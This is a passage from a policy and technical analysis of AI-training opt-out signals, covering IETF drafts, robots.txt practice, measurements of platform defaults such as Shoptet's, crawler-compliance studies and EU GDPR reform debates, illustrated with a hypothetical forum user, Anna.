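Publishers' most obvious complaint is that the companies can stop honouring the signal whenever they like. Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers depend on the companies' good faith.

Many publishers also thought they had already opted out. Under Kelley's draft, a robots.txt group for all crawlers never matches the token. A site that has barred every crawler for years has therefore expressed no preference about training, and a site that has barred Google-Extended has expressed one only to Google. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, advises operators to add the new group now and keep the old rules, since the companies will follow the old rules until they support the token. Kelley's rule is defensible, because people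 block crawlers for many reasons, including the cost of serving them. But it lets a data vendor respect every existing robots.txt file and still treat almost the whole web as having expressed no preference about training.

At Google, the token affects more than training. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's plan to treat a refusal through the token as a block on Google-Extended, unless the operator has a separate rule for that name. Google-Extended also covers grounding in the Gemini app, which is the use of web pages to support an answer as the model writes it. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding. A publisher that wants Gemini to cite its articles therefore has to accept training on them too. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports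 that Microsoft lets site operators refuse training and still appear in the answers of its assistant, Copilot.

Cooper objects that the token addresses last year's dispute. Publishers now worry at least as much about AI answers that replace visits to their sites, and Kelley's draft has no token for that use or for search. The working group is still arguing about AI Use, but the definition of search is mostly settled, so Google and Microsoft, which together have nearly the whole search market, could have supported a simple way to allow search and refuse training.

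Others fear that preferences could reach too far. In the December 2025 version, Keller and Thomson listed priorities that might justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, research, preservation and accessibility. For example, a library might ignore one to make its web archive easier to search. The later versions drop the list and leave the decision to the recipient and the law. Four rivals also announced a common practice within hours of each other, which raises a competition question. Nottingham (2026) raised the subject on the working group's mailing list on 25 November, in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*.

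### Other formats for the same purpose

Operators already have several other ways to refuse training. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a draft the working group has not adopted, defines preferences for search indexing and AI training. Cloudflare, an internet services company, uses this approach in the robots.txt files it manages for customers. A W3C community group published the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) to express the rights reservation in the EU's copyright directive. Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools for artists, introduced ai.txt in 2023. Software is meant to check it when downloading the files listed in a dataset, which may be long after a crawler found them.

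| Format | Where the operator puts it | How it refuses training |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler rules | robots.txt | `Disallow: /` under each crawler's name |
| AIPREF attachment draft | robots.txt or HTTP header | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` |
| Kelley's token | robots.txt | `Disallow: /` under `__usage_ai-training` |
| Content Signals | robots.txt | `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` |
| TDMRep | a file on the site, HTTP header or page | `tdm-reservation: 1` |
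| ai.txt | ai.txt | `Disallow` rules for types of file |

The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, recommends using many methods at once. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* mentions thirteen, including plain-language statements and firewall blocking. A publisher that follows this advice has to keep all of them consistent, and a developer misses any preference in a format that its software does not read.

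### Copyright law behind the signal

EU copyright law gives these signals more force than the IETF drafts do. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with that law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rights reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". A provider that puts such a model on the EU market therefore cannot ignore machine-readable reservations just because robots.txt is voluntary.

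The Code of Practice turns this into specific commitments. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Cooper counts most of the largest American and European model developers among the signatories. Signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, along with later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. They also agree to respect other suitable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically mature, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level.

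Google considers Kelley's proposal consistent with the Code because the Code recognises robots.txt as a primary method. The Code does recognise the file, but whether it covers the token is less clear. RFC 9309 covers instructions to crawlers about fetching, and no crawler is called `__usage_ai-training`, so a company could follow the specification exactly and disregard the new group. The Code's commitment would cover the token more clearly if the IETF added it to a later version of the specification, or if the token qualified as one of the other protocols the Code covers. In December 2025, the European Commission began consulting on which protocols should qualify, and it aims to publish a list.

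For Anna, the copyright route has gaps. The duty in Article 53 falls on providers of models, and neither the crawl operator nor the corpus builder provides one. Research organisations can also mine works to which they have lawful access despite a reservation. And Anna has no copyright in the post to reserve. Whether the forum's operator can reserve rights in it depends on the forum's terms. (Under the GDPR, the signal counts mainly as evidence that the site opposes scraping.)

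### Anna's thread

Suppose Anna asks the forum's operator to refuse training on the thread. The operator could do so with two lines in robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /threads/4821
```

Anyone can read robots.txt, so singling out one thread there invites people to look at it. A `Content-Usage` header on that page would be less conspicuous, as would the setting for individual pages that Microsoft plans to support. The operator has to agree to any of these, and it may not want to, because blocking training at Google would also keep the forum out of Gemini's answers, where singers might find it. An operator who is willing to help could protect Anna better by deleting the post, or at least her surname, so the signal is most useful if the post has to stay online.

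A developer cannot tell from the two lines whether a data subject has objected under Article 21. Keller and Thomson warn recipients not to assume who is behind a preference unless the method identifies its source, and a line in robots.txt implies only that the server is the source. The operator might be reserving copyright, passing on a member's wishes or acting on a general dislike of AI. The developer therefore has no reason to confirm receipt, answer within a month or demonstrate compelling grounds. If it ignores the signal, Anna cannot point to a request that it refused.

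The signal also doesn't apply to copies made before it was published. Illyes and Thomson specify that a crawler applies the preferences in force when it fetches a page. Later changes count only once the crawler has fetched both the new robots.txt and the page again. Crawlers may have copied the 2019 thread many times before the token existed, and those copies have no refusal attached. The attachment draft doesn't cover finding or removing them.

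Even a new copy can easily lose its preference on the way to the developer. The robots.txt file is separate from the thread, so the crawl operator has to store the preference alongside the page. An HTTP header survives if the operator saves the complete response, but a corpus builder that keeps only the text loses it. Under the vocabulary, the crawl operator may also store the thread and offer it for download, because collecting data is not AI Training. A developer that receives the thread without its preference would have to look up the forum's preferences itself, which requires the thread's address. OpenAI has promised to honour the signal but has not yet explained how, or whether it will check data that other organisations collected.

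The forum's refusal also does not cover copies of the post on other websites. OpenAI acknowledged this general problem in a 2024 paper for an IETF workshop, which called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears. The company was then developing Media Manager, a tool that would recognise creators' works across different sources. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) reports that the tool had still not appeared seven months after it was announced. Anna is in a weaker position than those creators because she has no work to register.

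Refusing training would also not address her worry that an employer might ask a chatbot about her, and that the chatbot might find the thread through a web search and summarise it. This counts as AI Use under the vocabulary, so the operator would need `ai-use=n` as well. Kelley's token does not cover AI Use.

One proposal in the September vocabulary would require a developer that distributes a model and wants to comply with preferences to pass on those attached to the training data, or to indicate which uses of the model are consistent with them. Companies that download released weights could then learn of restrictions they never saw on the original pages. The working group has not decided whether to keep the proposal. It also concerns files in bulk, so a company that received the weights would not find out that Anna's post was in the training data.

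### A DPV objection inside the signal

Since developers plan to read the signal anyway, it would be convenient if it could carry Anna's DPV message. Keller and Thomson allow other formats to use their model if someone defines a clear mapping in both directions. The mapping can be incomplete. Anna's prohibition on `ai:ModelTraining` could become "disallowed" for AI Training and "unknown" for the other categories.

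That mapping loses almost everything that makes her message an objection. The IETF model contains only files, categories of use and three values, so it cannot record a person, a legal right, the grounds or a quotation. In the other direction, software could produce only a prohibition on training with a particular file, without identifying who objects. The categories also differ slightly. `ai:ModelTraining` includes models that only classify text, which AI Training leaves out. `DataOperation`, which Anna would use when writing to the crawl operator, has no counterpart.

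The syntax does allow additional details, called parameters, after a semicolon. The forum's operator might try to add the missing information in a header:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n;right=A21;subject="Anna Berg"
```

The line is valid, but recipients must ignore parameters they do not know, and the vocabulary defines none. They would read `train-ai=n` and refuse training on the whole thread, including the posts of members who have no objection. Anna would get more than she asked for, while the developer would still not know that she had asked. A new label would have the opposite effect:

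```
Content-Usage: gdpr-objection="Anna Berg"
```

Recipients must also ignore unknown labels, so this line leaves every preference unknown and the developer can continue as before. Either version would also reveal Anna's name to everyone who opened the page and hint that something in it troubles her. The operator could replace the name with the address of a protected file containing the DPV message, but the recipient's software would need instructions to fetch and interpret it. Those instructions would have to be in a new IETF standards document updating the vocabulary, and the group has not yet agreed on the vocabulary's basic categories.

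Putting the IETF's terms into DPV would be easier. Keller and Thomson let other systems use the terms within a larger data model without going through the standards process, as long as the categories do not overlap confusingly. DPVCG could add AI Training as a narrower term beneath `ModelTraining`, and Anna's objection would then name the use with the same term as the developers' crawling software. She would still have to deliver the file separately.

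TDMRep has more room for a message like Anna's, because an operator can add a link to a policy written in ODRL, the language of her prohibition, alongside the yes-or-no reservation. But the policy is meant to tell developers how to obtain a licence from the rightsholder, and software built for that purpose would have no reason to look for a data subject. The operator would again have to publish the file on her behalf.

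A registry would come closest to letting Anna act for herself. Illyes and Thomson describe it as a database that links preferences to identifiers for the content and records who declared them. The vocabulary's definition of a declaring party includes her because it covers anyone who expresses a preference about an asset, not only its owner. Because the most restrictive preference takes precedence, her refusal would count even if the forum allowed training. But so would anyone else's, and a politician could use the registry to remove critical articles from training corpora. The registry would have to check that each person was entitled to object, and it would need a way to identify a single sentence within a thread. Illyes and Thomson mention registries only as an option that might suit certain contexts, and their draft does not specify one.

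## Who sets opt-out signals, and whether crawlers obey them

No such registry exists yet, so Anna depends on the choir forum's robots.txt, a file the forum's operator may never have opened. Companies that host websites or supply their software write this file for thousands of customers at once, and some now refuse AI training in it by default. A refusal helps Anna only if crawlers read it and comply.

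Refusals aimed at AI companies were rare before 2023. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for consent and payment rules on the web, reports that by April 2024 restrictions on AI crawlers covered more than 5% of the text in common training corpora and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Longpre and colleagues (2024), as cited in Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that contributed the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. Lawenda then investigated which people or companies had set these rules.

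### Tracing a signal to its author

In October 2026, he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded by Common Crawl, which publishes copies of a large part of the web and is the main source of web data for AI training. (Common Crawl is a real counterpart of the crawl operator in Anna's story.) Of these domains, 3,445,751 responded. Common Crawl's lists cover only part of each national web, from 13.4% of registered domains in Germany to 31.0% in Poland. To find out what they leave out, he also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, the only one of the five registries that publishes its full list.

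A site counted as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from all its pages or refused training in another recognised format, such as Content Signals or TDMRep. A plain-language refusal in robots.txt or a similar file also counted. A robots.txt file that barred every crawler did not count, because it did not mention AI.

Lawenda then compared the files with each other and with the templates that vendors use. He classed a file as a vendor default if it matched a template that includes the refusal unless the customer changes it, and as a vendor option if it matched a template that adds the refusal only after the customer switches it on. If a file matched no template but was byte-for-byte identical on at least two opting-out sites, he classed it as a shared file, which suggests a plugin or a copied list. He classed all other files as individual.

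The last category overstates site owners' role, because it includes vendor files with only one line changed. A language model given samples without Lawenda's classification labelled 43% of the individual files as machine-generated. On the simpler question of whether a site opts out at all, its labels matched his for 299 of 300 sites.

### Defaults and options

About 1.3% of the sites that responded, or 45,837, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

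The Czech and Slovak figures come mostly from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that 23 gained the refusal between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it in a single software release. A trial shop opened on 5 November already had the refusal selected. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

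Lawenda's figures for individual vendors show how much depends on the initial setting:

| Vendor | Initial setting | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, shops in Poland | refusal on | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, shops in Hungary | refusal on | 67.0% |
| Shoptet, shops in Slovakia | refusal on | 62.4% |
| Shoptet, shops in the Czech Republic | refusal on | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare, managed robots.txt | refusal off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
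| Squarespace, AI crawler setting | refusal off | 0.19% |

About 1% of Shoptet's shops explicitly allow all uses. The rest have no line on the subject, and it is unclear whether their owners cleared the setting or never had it.

People with a strong interest in refusing use the optional settings more. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of 1,182 artists and found that 49 of the 293 on Squarespace, or 17%, had turned on the opt-out setting. That is far above Lawenda's 0.19% but still low for a profession that overwhelmingly opposes AI training. In a separate survey of 203 artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After Liu and colleagues explained it, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it.

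### What Common Crawl's lists miss

In the random Slovak sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. As Lawenda acknowledges, this gap is almost automatic, because Common Crawl respects robots.txt and a site that bars its crawler, CCBot, rarely gets into its records. Among sites missing from the list, 2.75% barred CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the sites on it.

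Defaults also play a smaller role in the sample, where they set 30% of the opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list. Individual files made up 47% of the sample's opt-outs. Lawenda's finding that one platform's decision produces most of a country's refusals therefore holds for the sites in Common Crawl but apparently not for the Slovak web as a whole. He could not run the same check on the Czech list because the Czech registry does not publish its domains.

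Measuring refusals from Common Crawl's data will undercount them in the same way. The gap is good news for Anna because it suggests that blocking CCBot keeps a site out of Common Crawl.

### Delegated consent

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for signals, including refusals, that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. He compares it with cookie banners, where the companies that design them largely determine what visitors agree to. Banner designs often favour data collection, whereas Shoptet and IdoSell chose a default that favours the rightholder.

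A platform that opts its customers' sites out of AI training by default can protect owners who would never have acted, but it also decides for those who might have wanted their shop in a model's training data. If the platform sets no opt-out, its customers' sites stay open to AI crawlers, also without any decision by the owners.

Lawenda calls his four hypotheses exploratory because he formulated them after a first look at the data. In his statistical models, platforms account for 90% of the gap between the Czech and German rates and 84% of the gap between the Slovak and German rates. But he recognised the platforms from the same robots.txt files that contained the opt-outs, so the models show an association and cannot establish cause. They also count a shop that has replaced its platform's file as having no platform, which probably exaggerates the platforms' effect. Some companies block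 AI crawlers inside their networks, which leaves no trace in the files he collected and could bias the results in the other direction.

Lawenda also did not ask any site owners about their settings, so he could not distinguish a merchant who saw Shoptet's setting and agreed with it from one who never opened the page. He suggests interviewing owners. Their answers could matter legally because it is unsettled whether a vendor's default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

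### Crawlers that collect training data

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt by monitoring two websites for six months from September 2024. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

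This is encouraging for the best-known companies, but the evidence comes from two small sites and covers only crawlers that identified themselves. A crawler that posed as an ordinary browser would not have appeared in the count. A malicious program can also use a respectable crawler's name and make that crawler's owner appear to ignore opt-out signals.

Compliance also varies with the directive. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kim and others showing that some scrapers follow only some of the directives in a file. Bots generally complied less as the directives became stricter.

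A developer can also obtain a page from a site that has refused it without any crawler breaking a rule. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, collected robots.txt files from 582,281 popular websites, of which 42,930 named at least one crawler linked to language models. They counted 5,880 cases in which the rules for an AI company's own crawler conflicted with those for CCBot. If a site bars GPTBot but admits CCBot, Common Crawl can collect its pages, and OpenAI or anyone else can download the copy. FineWeb, a widely used training dataset made from Common Crawl's data, contains pages from sites that restrict AI training. (Some copies may simply be older than the restrictions, which is why some corpus builders now filter old crawls against current robots.txt files.)

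Cui and colleagues also looked for restricted text inside the models. Of the 2,622 sentences they tested, commercial models with closed weights had memorised 382 and open models 93. They present this as evidence of violations, but a model could have learned a sentence from a crawl that predates the ban or from another site that quoted the article. The result does show that a site's ban on crawlers doesn't guarantee that its text stays out of a model.

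### Programs that fetch pages for chatbots

A chatbot that an employer asks about Anna may look up the thread with a different program from the one that collects training data.

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked chatbots to open test sites and found that the fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt. Of 23 fetchers that outside developers ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never requested the file and only one read and obeyed it.

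OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, has since become less reliable at obeying opt-out signals. Cui and colleagues found it opening addresses that their test server disallowed, although OpenAI's documentation at the time promised compliance. OpenAI now writes there that "robots.txt rules may not apply", because a person starts each visit.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the current fetchers between September and November 2026. They put a unique code in each test page so that they could connect an answer to the request that had fetched the page. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested it. As far as they could tell, xAI's didn't either, and it gave the name of an ordinary browser, so operators cannot recognise it by name.

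Both test sites allowed every crawler, so no crawler broke a ban in the experiment. But a fetcher that does not read the file would miss any ban in it.

Seiden and colleagues studied what happens when a site opts out after chatbots have found it. They built 20 websites for invented people and companies, and showed each visiting program a different set of details, such as home towns and phone numbers. If a chatbot repeated a home town that only Google's crawler had received, its information must have come through Google.

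The sites stayed open for two months. Seiden and colleagues then took ten offline, banned all crawlers from the other ten, and questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Of the 18 chatbots that had returned information from the sites, 12 still did so for both groups of sites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's assistant, stopped doing so for both groups.

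This doesn't prove that any company ignored a ban, because the chatbots could have used copies made while the sites were open, and Seiden and colleagues did not test a site that had refused from the start. But it closely matches Anna's situation, as her thread has been online since 2019. Chen and colleagues found a similar delay on a smaller scale. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to more than a day.

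Chatbots can also get a site's content through search engines. Ten of the 18 chatbots returned details that the test sites had given only to a search engine's crawler. Some of these arrangements are public, such as Claude's use of Brave Search, but the researchers found no public documentation that Perplexity uses results from Google. The forum's operator could bar every known AI crawler and still see the thread in a chatbot's answer. To prevent this, the operator might have to remove the forum from search engines altogether, and few forums could do without the visitors they bring.

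### Whose wishes the signal expresses

Nobody consulted Anna about whether the choir forum should refuse AI training. If the forum does refuse, the refusal may come from its hosting company, a plugin or a file the operator copied years ago. If it does not, the operator may have decided to allow training or may never have heard of the choice.

Even when a site owner deliberately decides whether to block AI crawlers, the reasons may be unrelated to the people on the site's pages. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. The deals gave the publishers money or traffic and did not require the agreement of the people in the articles.

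An operator that refuses crawlers can also lose visitors. News publishers' weekly traffic fell by about 7% within six weeks after they blocked AI crawlers, according to a study from two American business schools, Rutgers and Wharton, reported by PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. A small forum may have less to lose, but its operator has a reason to hesitate before refusing crawlers on behalf of one person who isn't a member.

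Some site operators cannot add opt-outs to robots.txt even if they want to. Most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' sample used hosting services that did not let them edit the file. One of these services, Carbonmade, barred GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers. Anna would have been better protected on a forum hosted there than on one whose operator wanted to help but could not edit the file.

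Lawenda describes three ways for platforms to handle the choice. They can refuse by default and tell site owners how to change it, ask each owner when the site is set up, or set nothing and leave owners to act. All three involve only the platform and the site's owner, so even if a platform asked every customer and recorded every answer, a developer would still not know whether Anna objects.

A developer that skips a forum because of a default opt-out setting would protect the people named there only by accident, and only while the setting remained. Shoptet apparently added an opt-out to thousands of shops within a few weeks. It could remove the opt-out just as quickly, and people named on those shops' pages would have no reason to notice.

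## European rules on honouring opt-out signals

A platform can drop a default like Shoptet's at any time because EU privacy law does not require it to send any signal. The law also has few rules for companies that receive signals. Article 21(5) of the GDPR lets people object by automated means, but hardly anyone uses it. Draft guidance from regulators gives opt-outs an indirect role. The Commission's reform proposal of November 2025 would have made some signals binding, but the member states removed that part.

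### Why Article 21(5) has had so little effect

Article 21(5) is a single sentence that does not name a technical specification, appoint anyone to choose one, or specify what a company must do when it receives a signal. A company that has never built software to read a signal can say that it received no objection.

Do Not Track, the best-known attempt to fill this gap, is a browser setting that sends each website a request not to track the user. The W3C stopped work on it in 2019, after most websites had ignored it for years. A few sites still comply, including the EDPB's own. Visitors whose browsers send the request see a message there that the site will set no tracking cookies.

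A signal can have legal force without an official standard. In 2023 a Berlin court treated Do Not Track as a valid objection under Article 21(5), in a case brought by Germany's federation of consumer organisations against LinkedIn. The company had told its users that it did not respond to the signal. The decision came from a lower court and concerned visitors to LinkedIn's own site, whose browsers sent the signal directly to the company.

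Anna has no such contact. Article 21(5) applies "in the context of the use of information society services", a legal term that covers most online services, and she does not use the developer's. Her lawyer could argue that the choir forum is such a service and that the crawler copied the thread in the context of the forum's use, but Anna doesn't use the forum either.

Even if a signal reached the developer, Article 21(1) would require grounds relating to the objector's "particular situation". Objecting to direct marketing needs no grounds, so a yes-or-no signal is enough. But a general signal against AI training is identical for everyone who sends it, and on a literal reading it contains no grounds.

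Coded grounds might solve part of the problem. A signal could include a code for "this concerns my health" or "someone else published this", and each code would describe the sender's own situation, however many people sent it. But grounds apply to particular records. Someone else published the choir thread, while Anna published her own posts, so a signal covering all data about her could not accurately give one set of grounds. Sending the health code would also disclose a health condition to every recipient, including companies that hold no data about her.

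An argument more favourable to objectors is that the threshold is low, since a controller cannot refuse an objection just for being short. A developer that receives a million signals without supporting details might find it easier to honour them than to ask each sender for more, or it might reject them all unless a regulator intervenes. No EU court appears to have decided whether a general signal against AI training meets this threshold.

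### Opt-outs in the draft scraping guidelines

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping do not mention Article 21(5). In the draft, opt-outs matter mainly as part of the case a company has to make for relying on legitimate interests.

When a company weighs people's interests against its own, it has to consider what those people could reasonably expect. The EDPB wants it to take account of any restrictions on the scraped site, such as a robots.txt or ai.txt file, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.

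In two of its examples, the EDPB ties what a person can reasonably expect to the platform's position on scraping. In the first, a person uploads data to an open platform that has no ban on scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, so the person can reasonably expect developers to collect the data. In the second, the person cannot reasonably expect this, because the platform bans scraping in robots.txt, uses CAPTCHAs, and states on its site that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI development.

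In both examples the platform has informed its users, and the EDPB's general point is also limited to people who are aware of a site's restrictions. Read strictly, it does not help someone named on a Shoptet page who has never heard of the platform's default, or Anna, who has no reason to look at the forum's robots.txt file. Anna has a better argument because she published nothing, and the EDPB's rule of thumb is that people are more likely to expect others to use what they made public themselves.

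The principle of data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs, regardless of awareness. On this basis, the EDPB wants scrapers to exclude sites that clearly object to scraping. The draft does not declare it unlawful to ignore robots.txt, but a scraper that did so would have a weaker case on both points, and a regulator would have to judge it on the facts.

If people's interests outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards to reduce the impact on them, as long as these go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests a "discretionary and prior right to object" as one such safeguard. The draft does not define "discretionary", but since the ordinary right already exists, the word presumably means that people could object without giving grounds. A company that offered this right could accept a general signal as a complete objection, because it would no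 longer require the grounds that such a signal lacks. Companies do not have to offer this right, and one that is confident of passing the balancing test has little reason to.

The EDPB's other suggestion, the opt-out list, suits a forum member, who can give a username, but Anna would have to know about the thread and send its address. The draft does not propose a shared register or a common format, so each company would keep its own list, and Anna would have to repeat the process for every scraper and developer she could think of.

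A scraper is not responsible for the re-use of its dataset, so a developer that downloads a crawl has to do its own balancing test. For that test, the developer ought to know whether the original sites had refused scraping, which it cannot learn from a corpus of text without web addresses.

Some of the EDPB's recommendations would at least help Anna trace her data backwards. The board considers it good practice for companies to publish a searchable list of the domains and web addresses they scraped, with collection dates. A developer that uses someone else's dataset should also provide a way to contact the controller it came from, preferably a direct link. Anna could then search the developer's list for the choir forum and follow the links back to the corpus builder and the crawl operator. But the draft does not recommend that a crawl operator direct people to those who downloaded its files.

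The EDPB may still change any of this. In mid-November its website offered only version 1.0.

### The Commission's two articles

While the EDPB was interpreting the GDPR, the Commission proposed amending it. The November 2025 proposal, part of a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, included two new articles that dealt with opt-outs.

Unlike Article 21(5), Article 88b would have required websites to let people refuse cookies and exercise their right to object through "automated and machine-readable means", according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Websites would also have had to respect the choice, and large browser makers would have had four years to build in browser signals, according to Cornelißen. The Commission planned to ask European standards bodies for a common format.

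These objections would not have applied to AI training on web text. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains that the provisions covered only personal data stored on or read from someone's device, such as cookies. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU also lists them under data on people's devices, separately from the article on AI. Even there, the right to object seems to have covered only direct marketing. Anna's post is stored on the forum's server and in other organisations' copies, not on her device.

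Article 88c confirmed that companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law explicitly required consent. In return, they had to adopt safeguards, including "an unconditional right to object", which might not always be straightforward to implement (LexBlog, 2025). A recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, also mentioned respecting technical signals in a service that limit the use of its data for AI.

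Because this objection needed no grounds, a signal alone could have been a valid objection. But the article did not require developers to accept objections in machine-readable form, and the machine-readable channel the Commission proposed in Article 88b did not cover AI training. An extra sentence in Article 88b would have extended the channel to these objections, though the developer would still have had to find Anna's post.

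### What the Council kept

The Council, where member state governments negotiate, first removed the AI provision and later restored it. In April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, a compromise text explicitly opposed Article 88c. This went further than the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had asked. In February they had supported the article on condition that it came with safeguards, Agence Europe reported.

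The compromise text of 21 May still left out the AI provision and the plan to move the cookie rules into the GDPR, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes. By September the draft mentioned legitimate interests for AI only in a recital and no longer contained Article 88b.

The AI provision returned under the Irish presidency, which began in July. According to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), some governments had campaigned for a right to object, and the last compromise text before the vote included one under Article 21. The position the Council agreed on 21 October contains the provision as Article 88bis but no longer includes the unconditional right to object.

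The browser signals did not return. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that governments including those of Germany and France had opposed them and warned of harm to the European economy. The Council chose to leave the cookie rules in a separate directive and to reduce the number of banners by allowing more cookies without consent. People could refuse cookies on the remaining banners with one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months, but people would still have to refuse on each site separately.

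| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI training | Common, but disputed | Stated in Article 88c | Stated in Article 88bis |
| Objecting to AI training | Person gives grounds; controller can refuse on compelling ones | Unconditional | Ordinary Article 21 right |
| Automated signals | Allowed, with no set format | Compulsory for data on devices | No new duty |
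| Health data found in a training corpus | Forbidden in principle | Company removes it unless that takes disproportionate effort | Company deletes it or, if it cannot, keeps it out of outputs |

Cornelißen reads Article 88bis as extending the Article 21 right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Anna could then delete the condition that limits her DPV message to processing based on legitimate interests, but she would still have to state her grounds for objecting. The deletion would change little in practice, because scrapers seldom have another legal basis to rely on.

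Anna might get further with the Council's rule on sensitive data. Companies could have health data in a training corpus only if it was left there incidentally. They would have to delete any they found or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A message pointing to the sentence about Anna's epilepsy would presumably count as finding it. She would not have to describe her particular situation, and the company could not weigh its own interests against hers. Someone whose neighbour had posted about their debts could not use this rule, because financial data is not in a special category.

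Other parts of the Council's position could make objecting harder. Under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data, in which codes or placeholders replace names, would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. A corpus builder that received the crawl in this form could tell Anna that it holds no personal data about her. But her objection would reveal whom the sentence is about, which might make the text personal data again. The Council wants the EDPB to explain how pseudonymisation should work in practice, and this would be a good case to cover.

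The Council would also make it easier for companies to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. Anna needs access requests to find out who holds her post. If a privacy organisation used software to send such requests to every known developer on behalf of thousands of people, some developers would surely call them excessive. Cornelißen notes that it is unclear from the Council's announcement how far the power to refuse would go.

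### The dispute over Article 88bis

The privacy organisation noyb, which helped design the ADPC browser signal, argues in *AI* (2026) that under Article 88bis the commercial interests of AI companies would generally override people's fundamental rights. It warns that the change would affect even those who have never signed up with any AI developer, and would cover decades-old material, whether they posted it themselves or someone else did. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans".

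Cornelißen is less alarmed, arguing that the article would mostly write an existing practice into law, since developers already rely on legitimate interests, and that the balancing test would survive because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). If that is right, noyb goes too far in calling the processing automatically lawful. But the test could still become easier to pass, because an article that names AI as a legitimate purpose may influence a regulator or judge weighing Anna's interests against a developer's.

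The EDPB presents opt-out lists and prior objections as ways for a company to pass a balancing test that it might otherwise fail. If the test became easier, companies that expected to pass without these measures would lose the main legal incentive to offer them.

noyb also considers the reference to Article 21 worthless as a safeguard, because the right to object would apply without it. For scraped web text this is correct, since scrapers rely on legitimate interests. The reference could matter to a company's own customers if the company trained on their messages and claimed a different basis, such as its contract with them. On Cornelißen's reading, those customers would gain a right to object that they do not have today.

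Some governments objected on principle. According to Stroebele Romero, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should remain neutral between technologies, because legislators would otherwise have to amend it for each new one. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real personal data and to anonymise it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, also opposes the provision. In the spring, EDRi had welcomed the Council's early deletions from the Commission's proposal, including the removal of a narrower definition of personal data, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

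Industry groups replied that companies need a clear rule. *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated September, complains that a recital alone would leave room for different interpretations across the EU. The complaint is reasonable, though an article would remove only part of the uncertainty. The EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can cover AI training. Companies and regulators mostly disagree about the balancing test, which they would still have to apply case by case.

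The same letter welcomed the removal of Article 88b. So the industry wanted to keep the Commission's legal basis for AI but drop its provision on browser signals, and the Council's final text did both.

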